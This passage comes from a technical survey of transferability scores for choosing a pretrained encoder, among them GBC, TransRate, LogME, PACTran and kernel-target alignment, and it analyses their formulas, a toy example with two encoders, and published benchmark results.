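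where Σ is the average of the two class covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, and |Σ| is its determinant. The first term grows as the class means move apart relative to the spread. The second is positive if the classes differ in spread or shape. The transferability score, GBC, is minus the sum of the coefficients over all pairs of different classes, so less overlap means a higher score.

Estimating a full covariance matrix for every class would take far more examples than most datasets have. A simpler model can give each feature its own variance and ignore correlations (a diagonal covariance), or use one variance for all features (a spherical covariance). Switching between these two options reverses the ranking of the two example encoders.

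| Encoder | Distance between class means | Variances within a class | Overlap with separate variances | Overlap with one shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.92 | 0.078 and 9 | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| B | 4.80 | 3.24 and 1 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

With separate variances, the useful feature in A separates the classes almost perfectly. With a shared variance, the distracting feature raises the average to 4.54, so D is only 1.92²/(8 × 4.54) = 0.10 and the overlap is 0.90. (These variances divide by the number of examples in a class. The paper divides by one fewer, which changes the values but not the order.)

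Pándy and colleagues use the spherical covariance for image classification, after reducing the features to 64 dimensions with PCA. They use the diagonal covariance for segmentation, where every pixel counts as an example and data are plentiful. They chose the spherical version because it worked best for nine architectures on CIFAR-10, but their main test also includes those models and that dataset.

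The spherical version may have worked better because a single variance is easier to estimate. It also favours encoders whose label-carrying features vary a lot, as in B, and gradient descent learns those features faster. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

GBC also has a theoretical guarantee. For two equally common classes, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is at most half the overlap. This holds only if the classes are Gaussian with the assumed covariance and the encoder stays frozen. Even when the bound holds, it can be very loose. The spherical overlap for encoder A gives a bound of 45%, but a linear head classifies all four inputs correctly.

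In the main test, Pándy and colleagues fully fine-tuned the nine architectures on eight image datasets. GBC had an average weighted Kendall's tau of 0.47, compared with 0.39 for LEEP, 0.22 for the original H-score and 0.15 for LogME. It ranked the best model first on three datasets and in the top three on seven. With unweighted tau, its lead over LEEP was smaller, at 0.37 to 0.35. All the fine-tuning runs used the same learning rate, which may suit some architectures better than others. In the later re-test by Singh and colleagues, with tuned settings and other models, GBC averaged only 0.01.

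In a test on 17 segmentation datasets, with one source model trained on each, GBC chose the best source for 11 of the 17 targets and LogME for 10, but LogME had the higher weighted tau (0.63 against 0.59). When ranking image classification tasks for a fixed source model, GBC and LEEP both averaged 0.82. However, the tasks had different numbers of classes, and GBC tends to fall as classes are added because it sums over more pairs of classes.

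One can report the distance D instead of the overlap. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) does this for five chest X-ray datasets because the overlaps ranged over about eight orders of magnitude. With two classes, as in that paper, distance and overlap always give the same ranking. With more classes, the rankings can differ, because a sum of overlaps depends mostly on the pairs of classes that are hardest to separate, while a sum of distances depends mostly on the easiest pairs.

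### TransRate

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, start from mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. It equals the entropy of the features minus their average entropy within a class. Entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Cutting each of 128 features into ten bins, for instance, would give 10¹²⁸ bins. Huang and colleagues use the coding rate instead:

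R(Z, ε) = ½ log det( I + ZZᵀ/(nε) )

Z is the matrix of features, with one column for each of the n examples. With logarithms to base 2, R is approximately the number of bits per example needed to store the features with an error of at most ε. If the features are uncorrelated with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is ½ Σ log(1 + λ_j/ε), so a feature that varies much less than ε adds almost nothing. The score is

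TransRate = R(Z, ε) − Σ_c (n_c/n) R(Z_c, ε)

where Z_c holds the features of the n_c examples in class c. The first term is large if the features vary in many directions, which Huang and colleagues call completeness. The second term is small if each class occupies a small region, which they call compactness. They centre the features, rescale them so that all models have the same total variance, and set ε to 0.0001. They found that the results barely change once ε is below a threshold.

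The second term has a flaw when there are two classes. Huang and colleagues centre the dataset as a whole but not each class. Shifting a class does not change its entropy, but it can change the coding rate of its uncentred features. If two equally common classes have means +μ and −μ, then μ adds as much to each class's coding rate as to the whole dataset's, so the distance between the classes cancels out.

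Suppose an encoder maps the two inputs of class +1 to (1, 3) and (1, −3), and those of class −1 to (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The first feature equals the label and the H-score has its maximum value of 1, but TransRate is 0. With natural logarithms, TransRate is 0.04 for encoder A and 0.22 for encoder B. It ranks B first only because the two features vary together differently in the two classes. Centring each class before computing its coding rate would fix the problem. The problem matters less with many classes, because the means of a hundred classes can span 99 directions and the mean of any one class accounts for only one of them.

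To compare source datasets or architectures, Huang and colleagues also project the covariances using the inverse feature covariance multiplied by a matrix built from the class means. For balanced classes, the trace of this product is the H-score, up to a constant, so the results of these comparisons combine TransRate and the H-score.

Huang and colleagues tested TransRate on 32 pretrained models and 16 tasks, mostly in small pools. One pool had 11 ResNet-18 networks pretrained on different datasets. With Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) as the target, TransRate ranked the best four correctly, while the other scores misplaced the second-best. In another test, they kept only the first layers of a network and trained the rest from scratch. TransRate was the only score that found the best cut-off for both networks they tried, out of six options for one and four for the other. It was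 also the only one to pick the best of four self-supervised models for CIFAR-100. A random choice among four is right a quarter of the time, so the layer and self-supervised results are weak evidence individually.

### Later separability scores

Later scores try to measure how separable the classes will become during fine-tuning, as well as how separable they are at the start. SFDA, from Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Models Are Equal*, does this in two stages:

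1. Find the linear projection of the features that maximises the variance between classes relative to the variance within them, with some regularisation. Use the projected features to compute each example's probability of belonging to its correct class.
2. Move each example towards the average of the other classes, and repeat the first stage. An example with a probability of 0.9 moves a tenth of the way, and one with 0.2 moves four fifths. The score is the log-likelihood of the correct labels after this change.

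The second stage makes hard examples harder, because Shao and colleagues observed that models differ most on these during fine-tuning. But it does not update the encoder, and the first stage is still a linear classifier on frozen features. On 33 models and 11 tasks, they report an average gain of 59.1% in rank correlation over NLEEP, with a calculation 22.5 times as fast.

NCTI, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to gather tightly around their mean late in training. It measures how close a pretrained model's features already are to this state on the target data. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) found that ImageNet models with more collapsed features on the target data transferred better. But *Unleashing the power of Neural Collapse for Transferability Estimation*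 (2023) notes that collapse generally occurs in models that have already been fine-tuned. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *Occam's model*, object that an effect from late in training may be a poor guide to how a model will respond to fine-tuning.

Interclass distance and concept variance are two simpler scores. Interclass distance averages the Euclidean distance between examples of two different classes, then sums these averages over all pairs of classes. To compute concept variance, one finds the share of each example's neighbours that have a different label, with closer neighbours counting more, and takes the standard deviation of this share over all examples. Concept variance therefore measures how much the mixing of labels varies between examples, rather than the amount of mixing. It is zero if every example is surrounded by its own class, but also if all examples have equally mixed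 neighbours.

Interclass distance does not account for the spread within a class. The distance is 4.1 for encoder A and 5.0 for encoder B. Without the distracting feature, A's value would be 1.9, so more than half of its score comes from a feature unrelated to the label. Multiplying all features by ten would multiply the score by ten without changing what a linear head can learn.

Even so, interclass distance did well in the tests in *Occam's model*. Its weighted tau averaged 0.70 on seven image datasets with models from six families of vision transformer, compared with 0.38 for TransRate, 0.30 for concept variance, −0.11 for SFDA and −0.28 for NCTI. With larger versions of the same models, the average for interclass distance fell to 0.23. Singh and colleagues also tried cosine distance, which ignores the length of the feature vectors, and the average dropped from 0.70 to −0.16. This suggests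 that much of the score's success came from differences in the length of the models' feature vectors, which may not predict performance in another pool of models.

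## LogME: the Bayesian evidence of a linear head

The H-score fails on small samples because the best linear head can then usually fit any labels. LogME, short for logarithm of maximum evidence, also assumes a linear head and squared error, but it averages over all possible heads instead of taking the best one. Kaichao You and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for use with any kind of encoder, and for regression as well as classification.

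### From a linear head to the evidence

Let F be a matrix with one row of D features for each of the n examples, and let y hold the labels as numbers. LogME assumes that the labels arose in two steps:

1. Each weight of the head w comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/α.
2. Each label is the head's output, w·f_i, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/β.

A large α therefore makes large weights unlikely, and a large β means little noise. The evidence is the probability density that this model gives the actual labels, averaged over all values of the weights:

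p(y|F, α, β) = ∫ p(w|α) · p(y|F, w, β) dw

A head that fits the labels well adds little to this average if the prior p(w|α) makes such heads rare. Both factors are Gaussian, so the integral has an exact solution:

log p(y|F, α, β) = (n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ log|A|

with A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy. Here m is the average of w given the labels. It is also the solution of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, at a penalty strength of α/β.

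The terms in ‖Fm − y‖² and ‖m‖² penalise errors and large weights. The terms in log α and log|A| combine into a penalty for flexibility, −½ Σ log(1 + βσ_j/α), where the σ_j are the eigenvalues of FᵀF. Every direction in which the features could change the predictions adds to this penalty, even if the labels do not depend on that direction.

Nobody knows α and β in advance, so LogME uses the values that maximise the evidence. The algorithm starts from α = β = 1, computes m, and then repeats these updates:

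γ = Σ βσ_j/(α + βσ_j),  α ← γ/‖m‖²,  β ← (n − γ)/‖Fm − y‖²

γ is roughly the number of weights determined by the data rather than by the prior. Kaichao You and colleagues report that three rounds were enough in practice. LogME is the maximised log evidence divided by n.

Direct computation would require inverting the D × D matrix A in each round. LogME avoids this by computing a singular value decomposition, FᵀF = V diag(σ) Vᵀ, once. Each round then needs only matrix-vector products, because m = βV(Λ⁻¹(Vᵀ(Fᵀy))), where Λ is diagonal with entries α + βσ_j. For K outputs, the number of operations falls from the order of KD³ + nKD² to KD² + nKD + D³ + nD². With a thousand features, ten thousand examples and a thousand classes, it falls from about 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁰.

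The D³ term does not shrink when the sample is smaller. On tasks with two to nine classes and ten examples per class, Ding and colleagues counted 129 billion operations for LogME and 190 billion for extracting the features.

### Several outputs and several classes

For a regression task with several outputs, LogME computes the evidence for each output separately and takes the average. It handles classification the same way, treating each class as an output whose label is 1 for examples of that class and 0 for all others.

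This makes LogME values hard to compare between tasks. Suppose a head ignores the input and gives each of C equally common classes the output 1/C. Its log evidence per example is about

−½ log(2π) − ½ − ½ log( (1/C)(1 − 1/C) )

which is −0.73 for two classes, 0.89 for a hundred and 1.57 for 397. (Positive values are possible because the evidence is a density.) The baseline rises with the number of classes, while accuracy usually falls. In the original results, ten models scored between 0.29 and 0.47 on CIFAR-10, where they reached 96 to 98% accuracy, and between 1.70 and 1.76 on SUN, a set of scene photographs in 397 classes, where they reached 60 to 66%. This probably explains LogME's negative result in Agostinelli and colleagues' test on tasks with different numbers of classes.

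### The two encoders, with few examples and with many

For the two example encoders, with labels of +1 and −1, LogME ranks B first. Repeating each example ten times reverses the order. The copies add no information and only show how the formula depends on n.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| LogME, four examples | −1.37 | −1.30 |
| The same without the distracting feature | −0.74 | −1.26 |
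| LogME, each example ten times | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| The same without the distracting feature | −0.24 | −0.97 |

With four examples, neither encoder scores much better than −1.42, the score of a model that treats the labels as pure noise. The updates converge to α = 2.5 and β = 6.1 for A, and to α = 25 and β = 1.9 for B.

The difference comes from the single α that all weights share. Encoder A needs a weight near 1 on its useful feature, so the prior has to allow weights of that size (its standard deviation is 0.63). The same prior applies to the distracting feature, which takes the values 3 and −3, so under the prior it typically shifts the predicted labels by about 1.9. The actual labels don't vary with this feature, and the mismatch lowers A's log evidence by 0.64 per example. Encoder B needs only a small weight, so its prior has a standard deviation of 0.20, and its distracting feature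 takes the values 1 and −1, which reduces the loss to 0.04 per example.

As n grows, A's better fit adds to its log evidence in proportion to n, while the flexibility penalty grows only logarithmically. The distracting feature lowers A's total log evidence by 2.6 with four examples and by 4.0 with forty, so the reduction per example falls to 0.10. A already scores higher with two copies of each example, at −0.87 against −1.17.

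LogME therefore depends on the relative scale of the features, unlike the original H-score. Multiplying all features by the same number does not change LogME, because α can adjust to compensate, but stretching only the distracting feature lowers it.

### The original experiments

You et al. tested LogME on image and language models. For the image tasks with supervised models, they searched 49 combinations of learning rate and weight decay when fine-tuning each model.

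| Target tasks | Candidate pool | Weighted Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 9 image classification datasets | 10 supervised ImageNet models | 0.48 to 0.86 |
| Regression: scale, orientation and position of a drawn shape | the same 10 models | 0.84 |
| Aircraft classification | 4 self-supervised models | 1.00 |
| The same regression task | 3 self-supervised models | 1.00 |
| 7 language tasks from the GLUE collection | 4 to 8 language models | 0.53 to 1.00 |

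LogME had a higher weighted tau than LEEP on eight of the nine classification datasets, and a higher one than NCE on seven. On a set of texture photographs, whose classes have little in common with ImageNet's, LEEP and NCE both had negative taus, while LogME's was 0.48. You et al. also read these values as probabilities, using (τ + 1)/2, but that formula holds only for the ordinary Kendall's tau, not the weighted version they report.

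The published accuracies also let us calculate regret, the accuracy lost by choosing the model with the highest LogME instead of the best one. That model was the best on six of the nine datasets, and the average loss was 0.34 percentage points. LogME always ranked one of two standard image networks first, either Inception v3 or ResNet-152. Choosing Inception v3 every time would have lost 0.30 points, slightly less than LogME, but a user could not have known in advance to choose it. Choosing ResNet-152 every time would have lost 1.07. LogME also made one large error further down the ranking. On aircraft, it tied a small network, NASNet-A Mobile, for third place, although that model had the lowest accuracy by almost ten points.

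The three GLUE tasks with a perfect weighted tau of 1 had only four models each, and a random order of four models is correct one time in 24. On one of these tasks, RTE, the models' scores were −0.709, −0.723, −0.725 and −0.725. A head that outputs ½ for every example would score −0.726, so three of the four models were barely distinguishable from a head that ignores the text. The order of the last two depends on the fourth decimal place.

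LogME was much faster than fine-tuning. Scoring a ResNet-50 on the aircraft images took 50 seconds, including 37 to extract the features, while fine-tuning with the full search took 161,000 seconds, or about 45 hours. You et al. report this as a speed-up of 3,200 times. Compared with just one of the search's 49 training runs, the speed-up would be about 65 times. For a language model on a large GLUE task, it was only 86 times, because extracting the features took 1,130 of the 1,157 seconds needed for scoring.

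### Over-fitting

Maximum evidence is less prone to over-fitting, as the LogME paper's introduction says, but the abstract's claim that it is "immune to over-fitting" is too strong.

Averaging over the weights prevents the failure that affects the H-score. Suppose an encoder has more features than examples, and the feature vectors all have the same length and are at right angles. A linear head can then fit any labels perfectly. Under LogME's model, however, the labels of such examples are independent whatever the variance of the weights, so the evidence is the same as for pure noise. LogME would be −1.42 for any labels of +1 and −1.

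But a small sample can still mislead LogME. Suppose an encoder has one feature, which is +1 or −1 at random for each example, and the sample has four examples, two from each class. One time in eight, the feature matches the labels exactly, up to sign. The best β is then infinite, and so is LogME, although the feature is worthless on new data. Real encoders are not this simple, but the chance of a lucky match grows with the number of candidates.

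Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that a prior concentrated on one badly over-fitted solution has high evidence, because it gives the training labels a high probability. In one demonstration, they used a small neural network to set the average prediction of a Bayesian regression model and trained the network to maximise the evidence. The resulting model followed the training points closely but made confident errors elsewhere. LogME is much less prone to this kind of overfitting because it adjusts only α and β for each encoder.

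As a practical test, Ding and colleagues took 16 ResNet-50s with different kinds of pretraining, fully fine-tuned them on nine image tasks, and computed each score from small samples. The table gives the average Kendall's tau.

| Score | 2 examples per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| H-score | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Linear probe, training loss | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
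| Linear probe, error on held-out half of the sample | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

In a test by Ding et al., LogME predicted fine-tuning results only slightly better than a linear probe's training loss, which offers little protection against over-fitting, and worse than a probe tested on examples it had not seen. You et al. had found the opposite, but on only one dataset, Caltech (101 object categories), where LogME agreed with the fine-tuned results much better than a tuned probe's accuracy did. The test by Ding et al. does not show that over-fitting caused the differences in performance, because LogME and their probe also use different loss functions.

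### What the evidence measures

Lotfi and colleagues' main objection would apply even without over-fitting. The evidence is the probability a model assigns to the labels before learning from them. A user wants to know how well the model will predict new labels after training, and a model with low evidence can still do this well.

The connection is clearest if one splits the log evidence into a sum of predictions, one for each example:

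log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂|y₁) + … + log p(y_n|y₁, …, y_{n−1})

The last terms resemble a test on new data, because the model has already seen nearly all the examples. The first terms score predictions made from almost no data, but they count just as much. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2020) proved that the log evidence is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every size of held-out set, including the case where the model trains on no data.

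The two encoders show the effect. The following values use the fitted α and β and average over all orders of the four examples.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the first two labels | −3.41 | −2.79 |
| Log probability of the last two, given the first two | −2.09 | −2.41 |
| Log probability of all four | −5.49 | −5.20 |

After two examples, A predicts the remaining labels better than B. It has the lower LogME only because its prior made poor predictions at the start.

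Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger example. They drew 100 noisy points from a curve with nine frequencies and compared a model with all nine to a model with only three. The larger model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50, but the simpler model had the higher log evidence (53.8 against 28.9). On average, the simpler model's evidence would have stayed higher up to 297 points. A prior that expected smaller weights at high frequencies removed the problem without noticeably changing the larger model's final predictions. The original setup is close to LogME, which also uses a linear model with one prior variance for all weights but fits that variance to the data.

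Their results for neural networks are less directly relevant. They compared 25 image networks on CIFAR-100 at different fixed values of the prior precision, which corresponds to α. With a precision of 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate, but with low precisions the correlation was negative. The precision had little effect on accuracy. Fitting it to the data, as LogME does, made the correlation across all 25 networks positive, but a single fitted precision was not enough for the subset of plain convolutional networks. Lotfi and colleagues also had to approximate the evidence in a way that penalises large networks, whereas LogME computes it exactly.

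As a partial remedy, they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms of the sum and keeps only the predictions made after the first m − 1 examples. In the nine-frequency example, with 85 points to learn from, it favoured the larger model by 28.9 to 11.5. For the two encoders, dropping the first two terms puts A ahead, but this is not a clean test because α and β have already been fitted to all four labels. On CIFAR-100, the conditional version correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low precisions. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

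The conditional version requires the user to choose m, and Lotfi and colleagues expect that optimising it can still lead to over-fitting. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a 2024 post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, questions how well the conditional version works in deep learning. According to the post's ICLR poster, even this version may favour a model that generalises worse when there is little data. This is a serious limitation for transferability scores, because LogME most needs correcting when samples are small.

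### Class labels and PACTran

LogME assumes Gaussian noise, which leads to squared error and does not suit class labels. If the label for the correct class is 1, squared error penalises outputs of 2 and 0 equally, although 2 favours the correct class more strongly. Fine-tuning normally uses log-loss, which does not penalise a confident correct prediction.

Ding and colleagues designed PACTran to use log-loss while still averaging over heads. They start from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee about performance on new data. Let P be a prior distribution over heads, chosen without looking at the data, and let Q be any distribution over heads after training. With high probability,

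loss of Q on new data ≤ loss of Q on the n examples + KL(Q‖P)/λ + C

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, λ sets how much that movement costs, and C does not depend on Q. The Q that minimises the right-hand side gives it the value

−(1/λ) log ∫ P(h) exp(−λ · L̂(h)) dh + C

where L̂(h) is the average loss of head h on the examples. If λ = n and the loss is log-loss, the integral is the evidence. High evidence therefore does guarantee something about new data. But Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is no reason to choose models by their evidence. The guarantee is only an upper limit on the loss, and a model with a worse limit can still have the lower loss.

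With log-loss and a Gaussian prior, the integral has no exact solution. Ding and colleagues approximate the bound, which gives the version they call PACTran-Gaussian:

L̂(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2λσ₀²) + (KD/2λ) · log( 1 + λσ₀² · tr(H)/(KD) )

Here θ holds the K × D weights of a trained head for K classes, σ₀² is the variance of the prior, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ. Lower values predict better transfer. The first two terms are the usual training objective of a linear probe with a weight penalty. The last term is small if small changes to θ hardly affect the loss.

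In the test on 16 ResNet-50s, PACTran-Gaussian with fixed settings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.65 with two examples per class, 0.67 with five and 0.64 with ten. Its lead over LogME cannot be due to log-loss alone, because the linear probe's training loss in the table above is also a log-loss and did no better than LogME. Most of the gain seems to come from the flatness term.

The theory behind the formula is less secure than it looks. Ding and colleagues' fixed settings imply a λ of about 200n for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features. In standard versions of the bound, C grows in proportion to λ/n, so the bound probably guarantees very little at that setting. Ding and colleagues drop C because it is the same for every candidate, and the remaining terms are best judged by their results.

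The results were less one-sided in a second test, which used 108 models for answering questions about images. With 200 examples, PACTran-Gaussian reached a tau of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for the held-out error of a linear probe, 0.51 for LEEP and 0.40 for LogME. With 40 examples, LEEP did slightly better than PACTran-Gaussian (0.47 versus 0.45). All these models had learned a classification task in pretraining, which gives LEEP meaningful source labels.

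## Kernel-target alignment: how well the features' similarities match the labels

Kernel-target alignment compares examples in pairs and measures whether those with similar features also have the same label. It uses no linear head, unlike the H-score, LogME and PACTran, which rely on either the best head or an average over many.

The kernel matrix K holds the similarities. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of their features, K_ij = f_i·f_j. With labels of +1 and −1, the products y_i·y_j form a second matrix, yyᵀ, whose entries are +1 for pairs with the same label and −1 for all others. Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues proposed in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001) to treat both matrices as long vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them:

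alignment = ⟨K, yyᵀ⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖yyᵀ‖) = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖)

Here ⟨K, yyᵀ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of K and yyᵀ, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For encoder A, inputs 1 and 3 have different labels but a similarity of 7.5, while inputs 1 and 2 have the same label but a similarity of −8.2. The distracting feature causes both similarities. The alignment is 14.7/(4 × 36.2) = 0.10. For encoder B, the similarity is −16.6 for inputs 1 and 3 and 1.5 for inputs 1 and 2, and the alignment is 92.2/(4 × 36.2) = 0.64. The H-score ranks A above B instead. A's alignment is even below the chance level of 0.37, which is the average for either encoder over the three ways of splitting four inputs into two pairs.

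Alignment needs no matrix inverse, so it doesn't saturate as the H-score does when features outnumber examples.

### Centring the features

Plain alignment depends on where the features are centred. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, give an example with data at only two points. A share α of the examples lies at (−1, 0) with label −1, the rest lie at (1, 0) with label +1, and the similarity is the inner product plus 1. A vertical line separates the classes perfectly, yet plain alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²). This is 0.71 for balanced classes and 0.91 if one class makes up a tenth of the data, so the value changes with class balance even though the classes are equally well separated.

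To fix this, they subtract the average feature vector from every example before computing K, and centre the label matrix in the same way. In the two-point example, centred alignment is 1 for every α between 0 and 1.

The two encoders already have centred features, so plain and centred alignment give the same values. If we add 10 to encoder B's first feature for every input, plain alignment falls from 0.64 to 0.05, but centred alignment stays at 0.64. A linear head with an intercept can undo this offset completely. Such offsets are common because the features of many image networks are never negative.

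Cortes and colleagues also measured the correlation between alignment and accuracy across several kernels on five datasets. On three of them, centring changed the correlation by less than 0.02. On *kinematics* it raised the correlation from 0.86 to 0.96, and on *splice*, a classification task, from −0.45 to 0.95.

Researchers also use the centred version, known as centred kernel alignment (CKA), to compare two networks, replacing the label matrix with the second network's kernel matrix. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) relates CKA to several other ways of comparing representations.

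### What a high alignment guarantees

If centred alignment is high, a good predictor exists, and Cortes and colleagues write it down explicitly. It labels a new input x by averaging the known labels, each weighted by the similarity of its example to x:

h(x) = average of y′·K_c(x, x′) / √(average of K_c²)

where K_c is the centred similarity and the averages run over the data distribution. The average of y·h(x) equals the alignment ρ exactly. For labels with variance 1, it follows that the mean squared error of h is at most 2(1 − ρ). For classification, the error rate is at most 1 − ρ/Γ, where Γ is at least 1 and grows if some examples have much larger similarities than others.

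The squared-error bound is 0.73 for encoder B and 1.80 for encoder A. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1, so the bound is informative only if alignment exceeds one half. The classification-error bound for B is 54%, worse than guessing, although h classifies all four inputs correctly.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction, because a low alignment means that h fits badly, but a better head may exist. Up to a constant, h is the head produced by one step of gradient descent from zero. On encoder A, it gives the useful feature a weight of 0.11, while the best head gives it 0.96.

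Cristianini and colleagues had published a similar guarantee for plain alignment, but Cortes and colleagues found that its proof implicitly sets Γ to 1. Γ equals 1 only if every example has the same average squared similarity to the rest of the data, which would rarely be true of real data.

They also prove that the alignment of a sample approaches its true value at a rate of 1/√n. But if no similarity exceeds 1, the bound at 95% confidence allows an error of at least 223/√n, so it is uninformative below about 50,000 examples. In practice, alignment is probably much more stable than the theorem guarantees.

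### Which directions carry the label

The disagreement with the H-score becomes clear if one splits the features into uncorrelated directions. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues η_i of K/n, which are 9 and 1 for both encoders. Let p_i be the share of the label's variance that direction i explains, called its power. For two equally common classes and centred features,

H-score = Σ p_i,  alignment = Σ η_i·p_i / √(Σ η_i²)

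The second formula follows from one that Insulla and colleagues give for general kernels. Alignment weights the power in each direction by that direction's variance, whereas the H-score weights all directions equally. Encoder A has no power in its top direction and 92% in its second, so its alignment is (1 × 0.92)/9.06 = 0.10. Encoder B has 64% in its top direction and none in its second, so its alignment is (9 × 0.64)/9.06 = 0.64.

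The weighting makes sense because regression learns high-variance directions from fewer examples. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, and Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, derived this independently for kernel ridge regression, which here amounts to ridge regression on the features with penalty λ. In the notation of Jacot and colleagues, the trained head recovers on average a fraction

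η_i / (η_i + ϑ)

of the signal in direction i. The threshold ϑ solves the equation

ϑ = λ + (ϑ/n) · Σ η_i/(η_i + ϑ)

and falls towards λ as n grows. The head learns directions with a variance far above ϑ almost completely and those far below it hardly at all.

With only two directions, the threshold quickly becomes negligible, but real encoders have hundreds or thousands of directions. Suppose we give both A and B a thousand extra uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 and no relation to the label, and use almost no penalty.

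| Examples | Threshold | Signal recovered, A | Signal recovered, B | Label variance missed, A | Label variance missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 10% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The last two columns give what the average trained head leaves unexplained. Differences between random samples add further error, but in the approximation of Jacot and colleagues they multiply the unexplained part by a factor that depends only on the eigenvalues, λ and n, so it is the same for both encoders. B is better up to about 440 examples, and A is better beyond that. B's alignment is about six times A's at every sample size, because the formula for alignment does not include the number of examples.

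Canatar and colleagues describe how the label's power is distributed across the kernel's directions instead of reducing it to a single number. They sort the directions by eigenvalue, largest first, and define the cumulative power C(k) as the share of the label's power in the first k. They call this measure task-model alignment. If two tasks have the same inputs and kernel, and their labels contain no noise, the task with the higher C(k) at every k has the lower relative error at every sample size.

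For encoder A, C(1) is 0 and C(2) is 0.92. For encoder B, both are 0.64. The curves cross, so neither encoder is better at every sample size, even though their eigenvalues are identical. The pretrained models a user chooses between usually have different eigenvalues too, and Canatar and colleagues warn that cumulative power alone is then not enough to choose between them.

As a test, they trained a kernel to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for both pairs, but cumulative power rose faster for 0 and 1, and the error on new digits fell faster. Their formula for the error closely matched the measured learning curves. However, it uses eigenvalues and power from the full dataset, including the test examples, so it is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

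### Estimating the error instead of the similarity

Jacot and colleagues also found a way to estimate the error on new data from the training examples alone. Their kernel alignment risk estimator, or KARE, is

KARE = (1/n) yᵀ(K/n + λI)⁻² y / ( (1/n) tr (K/n + λI)⁻¹ )²

It is easier to read after multiplying top and bottom by λ²:

KARE = training error / ( (1/n) Σ λ/(λ + η_i) )²

where the sum runs over all n eigenvalues of K/n, including those that are zero. The term in brackets is close to 1 if the head is too constrained to fit much, and close to 0 if it can fit almost anything. A flexible head therefore has its small training error scaled up a great deal. In this form KARE is identical to generalised cross-validation, which Craven and Wahba proposed in 1978.

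For the two encoders, with the λ that gives each its lowest estimate, KARE is 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. Lower is better, so A comes first. With λ fixed at 5, A's value rises to 1.13 and B's stays at 0.69, because a strong penalty stops the head from using A's low-variance feature. (Four examples are far too few for the theory behind KARE, so these values only illustrate the formula.)

Jacot and colleagues tested KARE on handwritten 7s and 9s and on particle-physics data, with three kinds of kernel and 1,000 or 2,000 examples. KARE followed the measured error closely. With 200 digits, both KARE and fourfold cross-validation found the best settings of the kernel and λ, while the kernel's likelihood, a form of evidence, was highest at values of λ that were too large. They also object that multiplying K and λ by the same number changes this likelihood but not the predictions. LogME does not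 have this problem. They criticise classical alignment for ignoring λ and being insensitive to small eigenvalues, which is why it misses what encoder A can do.

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested the same formula on much larger networks. They used four ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and one with random weights, each on a different image dataset. They mostly used gradient features, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, instead of ordinary features. For each network they varied the number of examples and λ and compared the estimated error with the actual error. The correlations ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. For an estimate based on eigenvalues alone, they ranged from 0.08 to 0.98, even after its two free parameters were fitted to the actual errors.

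Each of these correlations is measured across sample sizes and penalties for a single network. They make the estimate a credible predictor of how well a head on fixed features will do, but they don't show that it can pick the best of several networks.

The same experiments show why the eigenvalues are not enough. Wei and colleagues found that the variance of a pretrained network's gradient features was spread over more directions than that of an untrained one, which by itself makes learning slower. Pretraining still helped because the label's power was concentrated much more in the top directions. On CIFAR-10, the error of a pretrained ResNet-18 fell in proportion to n^−0.16, compared with n^−0.06 for the untrained network. Ten times the data thus cut the pretrained network's error by 31% and the untrained network's by 13%.

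### Label-feature and label-gradient correlation

*A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (Deshpande, Achille and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to choose pretrained models by alignment. It treats the network's output as approximately linear in its weights during fine-tuning. With squared error, and ignoring the network's output before training, the loss then falls at an initial rate proportional to yᵀΘy, where Θ is the kernel matrix of the gradient features.

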